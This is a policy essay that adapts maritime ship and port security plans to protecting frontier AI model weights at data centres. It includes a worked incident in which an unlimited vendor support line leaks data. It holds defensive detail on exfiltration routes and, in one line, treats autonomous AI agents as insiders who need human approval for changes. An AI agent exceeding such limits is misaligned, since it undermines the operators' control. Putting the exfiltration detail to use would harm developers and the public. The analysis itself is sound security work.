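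| Government authorizes developers that want federal customers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry body certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves, with some government help | Low | Low | Low |

The government-enforced approach comes closest to the ship system. Congress would create an institute within the Department of Commerce. Developers would register their models, assess themselves and submit security plans. Officials would review and approve the plans and carry out inspections. Government specialists would also try to break in, and the institute could suspend the operations of a company that failed to comply.

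Unlike a private reviewer, an agency could use intelligence about who was planning an attack, compel a company to answer, and hire reviewers with security clearances. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the security of frontier developers is a national security responsibility that the government shouldn't leave to private business decisions. Their argument is most persuasive for sites that must withstand foreign intelligence agencies, because a company can't observe much of what those agencies do.

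A government could manage this work with its own staff, because there are far fewer AI sites than ships. The common argument for delegating, that governments lack the staff, applies to ships because they are numerous and scattered around the world. If a country had 30 AI sites, and a team of six spent three months a year on each, the agency would need about 45 full-time reviewers. Finding enough people who understand both AI networks and physical security would be hard, since developers can pay them much more.

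A more serious drawback is that a central office holding every site's plan would be an attractive target for spies. The agency could reduce the risk by having reviewers read each plan at the site and take away only their conclusions. Companies may also fear that officials would delay an approval to pressure them on an unrelated matter, so officials would need deadlines and companies a right of appeal. Government approval doesn't guarantee careful supervision. GAO found in 2008 that the Coast Guard, which approves plans for American ports, had never assessed whether its inspections worked.

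Private reviewers would correspond to the recognized security organizations that approve ship security plans for many flag states. They can hire specialists faster than a government can, and several groups already work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic may require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups may publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

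These arrangements show that a developer can let outsiders in without losing control of its secrets. But the four groups are known for studying the behavior and internals of AI models, and judging a building's shielding or guards requires different skills. The companies also chose their assessors and agreed to the terms, whereas bank examiners work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would station independent examiners inside AI developers, like those at banks and nuclear plants. It also cites the Pentagon's practice of placing staff in weapons factories to oversee the work as it happens.

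Private reviewers of AI sites would depend more on each customer's fees than reviewers of ships do. A classification society has thousands of customers, so losing a shipowner who dislikes its findings has little effect on its income. A reviewer with four developers as customers would lose about a quarter of its income if one left. Illinois forbids making an auditor's pay depend on the result, but the developer still chooses the auditor. A government could avoid this problem by assigning reviewers itself and paying them from a charge on all developers. Illinois and New York already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so this would be a small addition. Ship security rules also bar anyone from approving a plan they helped to write. A similar rule for AI sites would need to be stricter, because a reviewer with so few customers could easily sell advice to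 a developer at one site and approve its plan at another.

An industry body would know the technology well, and Mitch and colleagues suggest that companies might take rules more seriously if they had helped write them. But the body would need to attract members, which would push its standards down. It would also have to let competitors' employees judge one another's defences or hire a separate staff. The payment card industry can enforce its security standard because a shop that ignores it may lose the ability to accept cards. An AI industry body would need a similar penalty, such as cloud providers refusing to host developers it had not certified.

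Self-approval is quick, cheap and good for secrecy, and the people who run a site know it best. It would be adequate for small corrections and for checks between outside reviews, but weak as the main safeguard, because the company would not suffer all the harm from a theft.

### Is a data centre more like a port than a ship?

A data centre stays in one place, depends on the local power supply and police, and answers to the government of the country where it stands. It can't change its flag as a ship can. In these ways it is more like a port facility, which has a different kind of approval under the ISPS Code.

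For a ship, the company carries out the security assessment, and the flag state or its delegate approves the plan. For a port facility, the host government is responsible for the assessment and must itself review and approve it (A/15). It must also approve the plan based on that assessment (A/16). The government may not delegate either approval (A/4.3), but it may have a recognized security organization carry out the assessment, and such an organization may also write the plan.

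The Code doesn't explain the difference, but there are plausible reasons for it. Port facilities are close to the officials responsible for them, while a ship may rarely visit its flag state. An attack on a port would also mostly harm the country that approved its plan, so that country's government has more reason to be careful.

| | Ship | Port facility | Better fit for an AI site |
|---|---|---|---|
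| Who assesses the risks | The company | The host government | Both together: the government knows more about attackers, the company about its network |
| Who approves the plan | Flag state or its delegate | Host government only | Port facility |
| Can one plan cover several places? | Each ship must carry its own | Yes, if the facilities are similar and have the same operator, and the government agrees | Ship |
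| Can foreign officials inspect? | Yes, in their own ports | The Code gives them no such right | Neither |

The port rule, which keeps approval with the government, seems better for frontier weights. Port inspectors can inspect a ship several times a year and report problems to the flag state, but an AI site would have few outside visitors, so the approver's mistakes could go unnoticed for years. A government also has less need to delegate when there are so few sites. It could still hire private specialists to test the defences and advise on the plan, as long as an official made the decision and was accountable for it.

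The port comparison fails because the weights may be in several countries at once, and a host government has no authority over copies abroad. A ship remains under its flag state's authority wherever it goes. For a model, the nearest counterpart to a flag state would be the government of the country where its developer is based.

One solution is to treat the building as a port and the developer as the operator of a ship that uses it. The host government would approve building-related arrangements, such as the perimeter, guards and power. The developer's home government would approve who can reach the weights, how the developer encrypts them and where it keeps copies. If the two governments' requirements differed, the stricter one would apply, as it does when a ship and a port are at different ISPS levels. One federal agency could do both jobs at an American developer's site in Texas. Two governments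 would be involved only at foreign sites, such as a data centre in the Gulf that an American developer rents.

Under this arrangement neither government would see the full plan, so there may be a gap between its two parts. The governments would have to exchange at least their conclusions, and someone would have to check that the building's alarms and the developer's response worked together. If the governments don't trust each other enough to do that, it might be safer to keep the weights in their home country.

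### What could replace port state control?

A ship has to enter foreign ports to earn money, which gives many governments an opportunity to inspect it. An AI site doesn't move, so if its own government approved a poor plan, no foreign official would automatically have a chance to notice.

Shipping has the same difficulty with port facilities, and the United States has found a way around it. Under a law passed in 2002, the U.S. Coast Guard visits foreign ports, by agreement with their governments, to assess their defences against terrorism. If it finds a port's defences inadequate, it can impose conditions on ships that have recently called there, such as requiring them to post extra guards while in that port. The Coast Guard can't order a foreign port to build a fence, but these conditions can make the port less attractive to shipping companies. Something similar might work for AI sites,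 because they also depend on things from other countries.

**Chips.** A large AI site needs many thousands of advanced chips, and only a few countries can supply them. An exporting country could require the buyer to have an approved site plan. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export rules that let foreign companies build large data centres with American chips once they had met security standards. The rules also covered the protection of unpublished weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May, before companies had to comply. It has since created two programmes for exporting American AI, and the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* recommends adding new security guarantees to them.

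An export condition has most force before the chips are delivered. Afterwards, the exporter can still refuse to supply replacements or the next generation of chips. That matters to a site that wants to stay at the frontier, but it may take years to have an effect. Export conditions are also more one-sided than port inspections. Any country with a port can detain an American ship, but few could withhold anything comparable from a data centre in the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

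**Contracts.** A developer that rents computers can require their owner, by contract, to have an approved security plan and let the developer inspect the building. Large customers can require the same of the developer. Under the second of RAND's regimes, federal agencies would buy only from developers whose security plans had passed a third-party assessment. Contracts work easily across borders without a treaty. But they protect only what the customer cares about, and a bank that uses a model to answer its clients' questions may care a lot about its own data and very little about whether a spy copies the weights.

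**Access to the market.** A model may have to meet the rules of every place where it is sold, even if its data centre never moves. This is probably the closest existing counterpart to port state control. The EU can apply its rules to a model developed in California, and New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. Both could in principle ask how the weights are protected at a site in another jurisdiction, and the EU can order a recall. However, neither could send inspectors to the site, and their rules might never cover a model that a company used only for its own research, which is the kind of model the SL5 draft was mainly written to protect.

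**Treaty inspection.** Governments could agree to let inspectors from one another or an international agency into AI sites. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Governments would find it harder to agree on security inspections, because checking for weak defences requires knowing how someone could break in, while checking for an illegal training run requires only a rough knowledge of what the computers are doing. A rival government would want to know how to break in, and might send spies as inspectors.

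Trager and colleagues suggest a less intrusive arrangement. An international body would certify countries, and its members would refuse to export specialized chips to uncertified countries or to import products that depend on those countries' AI. For site security, the body could examine how a government approves and tests plans without reading any of them. A government with a good procedure might still occasionally approve a bad plan, but that would be easier to accept than foreign inspectors in a weight enclave.

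Conditions on market access and chip exports look like the most practical options for the next few years. The EU's AI Office could ask for evidence that a developer's home government had approved a plan for every site holding a model's weights, and countries that export chips could require the same for new sites abroad. Neither would help much against a government that wanted its companies to take risks with security, especially if the country could make its own chips and sell its models at home.

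### Could developers choose a lenient country?

Shipowners can choose a flag without moving the ship, which is why critics worry about open registries, although the largest ones have better records than their reputation suggests. Developers have less freedom because an AI campus takes years to build and needs an enormous power supply, so they are unlikely to abandon one over a strict inspector.

The risk is greater before a site is built and for copies of the weights. Governments compete for the investment that data centres bring, and a host may see strict approval as a disadvantage. If a thief copies a model from its territory, most of the harm may fall on the developer or on people in other countries. A developer with sites in two countries can also send its weights between them in hours, so it could point to the stricter site as evidence of good security while keeping its working copies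 at the other.

A rule that applies to the developer wherever it stores weights would deal with much of this. The developer's home government could forbid it to store frontier weights at any site, in any country, that lacks an approved plan, and could refuse to recognize approvals from countries with poor supervision. The developer could escape the rule only by moving its headquarters, which would be far more disruptive than reflagging a ship. The home government would need to know where all the copies were, so the developer would have to give the EU code's register of locations to an official instead of keeping it inside the company.

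American states can't do this very well on their own. A state can punish a company that operates there, but it would struggle to inspect a building in another state, let alone another country. Levi and colleagues also note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws on AI developers. In case federal policy changes, Illinois lets developers comply with an equivalent federal standard instead of its own, if that standard also requires independent audits.

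### Checking a plan that has to stay secret

Foreign inspectors normally have to judge a ship's security by observing its crew, without reading its plan. This method would work less well for networks, because a visitor can see whether someone is guarding a gangway but not whether a firewall has a flaw.

The approver must at least read the whole plan. Illinois's rules for auditors would suit this, because they let a reviewer study an unredacted plan in a locked room at the site and leave without a copy. But the reviewer would need enough time. Someone who isn't allowed to take notes can't easily compare plans for different sites or hand the work to a colleague.

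Other inspectors could rely mostly on tests like those in the site's own drills, such as timing the guards' response to an alarm. They would need to know what result the plan is supposed to achieve, but wouldn't need to see the plan itself. A test can't replace a review because it only shows how the defences performed on one day against one method. But a company that hadn't put its plan into practice would find it hard to pass.

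An inspector may sometimes need to see part of the plan, as a port inspector does when there are clear grounds to suspect a ship. The approver could calculate a short code from the text of each section, which would change if anyone altered a single word, and give the codes to foreign inspectors in advance. If the company later agreed to show an inspector the section on alarms, the inspector could use its code to confirm that it was the text the approver had read. If the approver added random characters to each section before calculating its code, inspectors could learn nothing useful about the other sections from their codes. This is an inference from standard cryptography, and no AI law or standard mentioned here requires it.

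The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with similar problems inside buildings. A country that receives a surprise inspection may remove sensitive papers from view, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Inspectors at an AI site could see the vestibule, the guards' records and the sealed racks while the screens were off. They would learn little about the network, so the home government's approval would still matter most.

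The rules for AI site plans should be public, even if the plans are confidential. The ISPS Code works this way, so anybody can judge whether its rules are sensible. The American government has recently been less open about its rules for AI. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August 2026 that officials were working with AI companies on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had attacked the strategy as "ad-hoc". By mid-October the administration had an unpublished framework that *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) describes as a de facto licensing system for models. Because the framework was unpublished, it was unclear which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. If governments approved site plans under unpublished rules, a foreign regulator could not tell what an approval meant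 and would have little reason to accept it.

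## What would a plan for one AI site contain?

This section illustrates a plan for an invented site. A developer leases a building that holds a training cluster of 100,000 chips. The developer's researchers also use the finished model there, but the site serves no outside customers. The landlord operates the outer doors, power and cooling. The developer keeps a backup copy of the weights, which take up 1 terabyte, at a smaller site it owns 300 kilometres away. It wants both sites to reach SL3, the level meant to withstand crime syndicates and corrupt insiders.

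### The assessment

The assessor decides that four assets matter most:

- The weights. The main site holds the working copy, and the backup site holds an encrypted one.
- The checkpoints, which are the saved copies of the unfinished model from which a stopped run restarts. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. If the run lasts 90 days and the developer keeps one checkpoint a day, the site will end up with 90 copies, and the last few will be nearly as good as the finished model.
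- The encryption keys. A thief who has them can read the backup copy as easily as the original.
- The management network, which connects small controllers built into the servers. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, the draft that NIST published in July, explain that administrators use these controllers to monitor, restart and repair machines remotely. The controllers work independently of a server's operating system and can change how it starts up, so an intruder who controls one can get around many of the server's own defences.

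The assessor must also decide what has to keep running during an incident. The training run is the building's main purpose, but it can stop and restart from a checkpoint. Researchers can manage without the model for a day. Cooling, fire protection, door locks, cameras and log collection must keep running. So must the encryption key service, because without it nobody could restart the run or open the backup. The landlord provides the cooling, so the developer depends on another firm for one of its critical operations.

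Of the weaknesses the assessor finds, three are most worth fixing:

1. The server manufacturer can reach the management network from outside over its own support line, which bypasses the limit on outgoing data. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so the manufacturer's engineers use the line often.
2. Almost any program that a training engineer runs can read the checkpoints, although only a few people can reach the finished weights.
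3. Either of two administrators, working alone, can fetch both the backup copy and the key that opens it.

Each of these weaknesses lets a thief avoid the site's strongest defences, and a higher fence would not fix any of them. The developer can fix them fairly cheaply, for less than the cost of the fence, by putting the support line behind the limit, restricting access to the checkpoints, and splitting the backup key so that opening the copy takes two people.

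The Code requires a port facility assessment to consider how effectively each countermeasure would reduce vulnerability (A/15.5), but it does not require this of a ship security assessment (A/8.4). The port rule seems better for an AI site, where there are many possible measures and some are expensive.

### The ship plan's eighteen items

The table takes the items in the order in which IMO lists them. The counterparts and verdicts are inferences.

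| | Ship security plan | Counterpart at the main site | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeping out weapons and dangerous devices | Keeping out storage drives, phones and unapproved hardware as well | Needs changing |
| 2 | Restricted areas | Machine halls, key room and network room, on a floor plan and a network diagram | Needs changing |
| 3 | Unauthorized access to the ship | Entry to the building and logins to its systems | Needs changing |
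| 4 | Response to threats and breaches | Cutting connections and preserving evidence, with cooling, locks and logs still running | Needs changing |
| 5 | Government instructions at ISPS level 3 | None until a government sets alert levels for AI sites | No use yet |
| 6 | Evacuation | Clearing the halls and checking for drives at the assembly point | Carries over |
| 7 | Security duties of everyone on board | Duties of staff, guards and contractors | Carries over |
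| 8 | Audits | Audits by people who don't run the site's security | Carries over |
| 9 | Training, drills and exercises | The same, including the landlord's guards | Carries over |
| 10 | Working with the port facility | Written agreement with the landlord | Carries over |
| 11 | Periodic review and updating | Yearly review, and another after any major change to the network | Needs changing |
| 12 | Reporting of incidents | The same duty, with a threshold for automated alerts | Needs changing |
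| 13 | Ship security officer | Site security officer, with a deputy on every shift | Carries over |
| 14 | Company security officer and 24-hour contact details | One officer responsible for both sites | Carries over |
| 15 | Inspection and maintenance of security equipment | Cameras, locks, sensors and the device that limits outgoing data | Carries over |
| 16 | How often to test the equipment | A schedule for each device | Carries over |
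| 17 | Location of the silent alarm's activation points | Guard desk and control room, recorded in a separate document | Carries over |
| 18 | Instructions for the silent alarm | The same, using a line outside the company's network | Carries over |

Eleven of the eighteen items in the ship plan carry over, but a developer who copied only those would have done very little to stop a thief. They include all four items about people and contacts and all four about equipment and the silent alarm. All three items about keeping people and things out need changing, and so does the response to a breach.

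Item 5 could quickly become useful if a government took on the power to set alert levels. Until then, the developer has to set its own, and the plan should name the person who sets them.

### What the ship list leaves out

The plan for this site would need at least seven more entries:

- The attacker. The plan names SL3 as the level that its measures have to meet.
- Outgoing data. The plan sets a limit for each alert level and names the people who may raise it.
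- Remote administration. It lists every connection through which someone can manage the machines from outside, who may open each one, and how staff can shut it.
- Key custody. No one person can obtain a complete key, and a spare is kept away from the data it opens.
- Copies at other sites. A register covers the backup and every checkpoint, with a date for deleting each one.
- Disposal of storage media. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, but a drive that has held weights must be destroyed on site while two people watch.
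- AI agents. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders, so the plan limits what an agent may change without a person's approval.

The Code's list for port facilities (A/16.3) adds two useful items. The first is cargo security, which the ship list leaves to the guidance in Part B. At an AI site, this would cover deliveries of chips and incoming data. The second is a procedure for responding when a visiting ship sets off its silent alarm. The landlord would need a similar procedure for the developer's alarm.

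### An incident during a repair visit

Suppose the developer has adopted this plan and is still fixing the three weaknesses. It keeps the manufacturer's support line closed except during repair visits, but has not yet applied the limit on outgoing data to that line. Two technicians from the manufacturer arrive to replace some faulty servers, and staff open the line for them.

At 14:00, monitoring software shows that the line has been sending 200 megabits per second since 11:20, a total of 240 gigabytes. Nobody noticed earlier because repair visits always produce some traffic.

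The analyst on duty finds the security officer's number in the plan and calls. The officer orders a network engineer to cut the line, which is done by 14:10. Neither the analyst nor the officer has to ask permission or work out who is in charge. Another hour's delay would have let out a further 90 gigabytes.

By 14:30 the technicians have stopped work. Their escort's log records which servers they opened and when. They agreed on arrival that staff could examine their equipment, so they hand over a laptop. If they had insisted on leaving, the guards might have had little legal power to stop them. The guards are private employees and lack the wide authority that a ship's master has over the people on board. The plan should therefore specify when they should call the police.

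The officer also raises the alert level. Staff lower the limit on the site's other outgoing connections, and the backup site suspends all transfers. The landlord closes the loading dock and saves the recordings from the outer cameras, as it had agreed in writing to do.

The plan helps much less from about 15:30. Nobody can tell what was in the 240 gigabytes, because the connection was encrypted. The amount is less than a quarter of the full weights, but a thief who had compressed the model to a sixteenth of its size could have sent all of it in about 42 minutes. The officer has to assume that the whole model may have been stolen.

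The officer may also pause the training run, but must judge whether that would be wise, because the plan can't specify this in advance. At $2 per chip per hour, stopping until 08:00 the next morning would cost about $3.3 million. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack. Because the line has already been cut, the main remaining reason to pause is possible tampering, so the officer lets the run continue while engineers check the latest checkpoint against earlier ones.

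At 18:00 the manufacturer calls back to explain. When the servers crashed, they saved the contents of their memory to files, and the technicians' diagnostic tool uploaded the files for engineers at head office to study. Nobody was trying to steal anything. But the servers were training the model when they crashed, and a machine has to decrypt weights before it can work on them. Pieces of the model may therefore be stored unencrypted on the manufacturer's computers.

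Better hardware could have prevented this. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want for SL5, a chip encrypts its data again before the rest of the server can read it, so the uploaded files would have contained nothing useful. They note that commercial chips do not yet meet all their requirements.

On Wednesday morning the developer has to decide whom to tell. The plan uses the Code's broad definition of a security incident, so the officer must report the upload to whoever approved the plan, even though it was an accident. The plan does not specify how much of a model has to leave before the developer should treat it as lost, or whether the public has a right to know. The developer can only ask the manufacturer to delete the files.

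The officer keeps the line closed and proposes two amendments. The first would apply the limit on outgoing data to the line before anyone uses it again, and the second would bar all tools from uploading memory from a machine that has held weights.

### Do suitable documents already exist?

American intelligence agencies already have a rule that might have prevented the upload. In their secure rooms, called SCIFs, staff must control any computerized diagnostic equipment so that classified data can't move onto it, and must document how they do this. They must also remove and destroy the disks from worn-out copiers. These requirements appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), which implements the directive ICD 705. The SL5 draft models its Red Zones on SCIFs,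 so a developer might reasonably ask why it should borrow a plan from shipping when rules this close to its needs already exist.

The paperwork for a SCIF is the strongest alternative to a ship-style plan. Each room has a security officer, who writes operating procedures that must be "tailored to a specific SCIF", and a government accrediting official approves them. The officer reviews the procedures at least once a year, inspects the room every year and sends the results to the official. The official or a representative inspects the room before accreditation and then at least every five years, and can suspend the accreditation if conditions are unsatisfactory. The room then closes and staff move the secret material to another SCIF. If two agencies share a room, they usually need a written agreement on what the host and the tenant will each do.

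SCIFs must also have an emergency plan, which covers fires, civil unrest, alarm failures and the emergency destruction of secrets. The ship list has no equivalent of emergency destruction, which could be useful at an AI site. If a mob or an army were about to overrun the building, staff could destroy the encryption keys much faster than they could shred thousands of drives. The invented developer could do this without losing the model because it has a backup. But the backup needs a different key, or one panicked order could destroy the model at both sites.

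SCIF accreditation has two drawbacks for a developer. It covers only the room, so the computers inside need a separate accreditation under another directive. It also exists to protect government secrets, so a company training a commercial model would normally have no government official to accredit its building. The SL5 draft proposes self-certification instead, which removes the outside check.

Computer systems have their own kind of plan, the system security plan. American federal agencies must write one for each of their systems, and private companies may choose to follow the same guidance. The security measures in a plan usually come from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that covers buildings and staff as well as networks. NIST's *Developing Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Plans for Systems* (2025), a draft of the current guidance, recommends that a plan define the system's boundary, show where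 data enters and leaves, and describe exchanges with outside systems. (C-SCRM is the management of cybersecurity risks in the supply chain.) The plan also draws on an inventory that can record which rack a component is in.

For the invented site, that would reveal the manufacturer's support line much better than a ship security plan would. It would be less useful to the duty officer at 14:00, because the incident response plan and the contingency plan are usually separate documents. The boundary also goes around the computer system, so it could easily leave out the landlord's doors and cooling. An official in the organization approves the plan, then decides separately whether the system may operate.

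### What common standards miss in AI training

Even a developer that followed all this guidance could leave the invented site's main weaknesses in place. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation compared the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models with widely used security standards, including SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a type of audit that business customers often request. It concluded that these standards work well in the settings they were written for, but were not designed for AI training.

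Several of the gaps it found apply directly to the invented site:

| Gap in common standards | Consequence at the invented site |
|---|---|
| Too little on protecting checkpoints | The developer could pass an audit while most training programs can still read them |
| Defences concentrate on traffic entering and leaving | Most traffic runs between chips, in volumes too large for the usual inspection tools |
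| The management network needs more protection than it usually gets | An intruder who takes over one controller may be able to spread across the cluster |
| No shared terms for AI incidents | Staff may not know how to classify an upload that contains pieces of a model |

The foundation recommends starting from the strictest set of SP 800-53 measures and adapting it. Developers should treat checkpoint storage and the management network as highly sensitive, and write response procedures for events such as weight theft and tampering with checkpoints. The foundation's analysis covers only data centres whose single owner is also the only tenant. The invented site also has a landlord, which creates problems the analysis doesn't address. Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar problem in shared data centres, where the users, the model's owner and the operator each have to protect themselves from the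 others.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53 for AI, and one of the planned versions is for developers. In October 2026 it renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order required agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence". By then the project had issued a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which is a different use case from the one for developers. The SL5 draft also adapts SP 800-53, though still only partially.

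A ship-style plan would give the building a single document that people can use during an incident. Without it, the duty officer on that Tuesday would have needed the incident response plan, the contingency plan, the rules for visitors and the agreement with the landlord, and might have found that they conflicted on who could cut the line. The plan would also set out in advance what changes at each alert level, and a reviewer from outside the company would see both the assessment and the plan. The developer would still need the measures in SP 800-53 and the SL5 draft, because a plan can't close technical gaps, such as the inability to inspect traffic between chips if no tool can do it.

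The drawback is having another document to keep up to date. If the site plan repeated the list of machines in the system security plan, one of the lists would soon be wrong. NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, which announced the final guidance in June 2026, encourages organizations to keep such information in machine-readable form so that software can update it. The site plan should therefore be short. It could refer to the system security plan for technical details and set out the duties, telephone numbers, alert levels and agreements between firms.

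A developer that already has a thorough system security plan, SCIF-style procedures for the building and a detailed agreement with its landlord could write the site plan in a few weeks, mostly by combining existing material. The outside review would take longer and would probably be the most valuable part for that developer.
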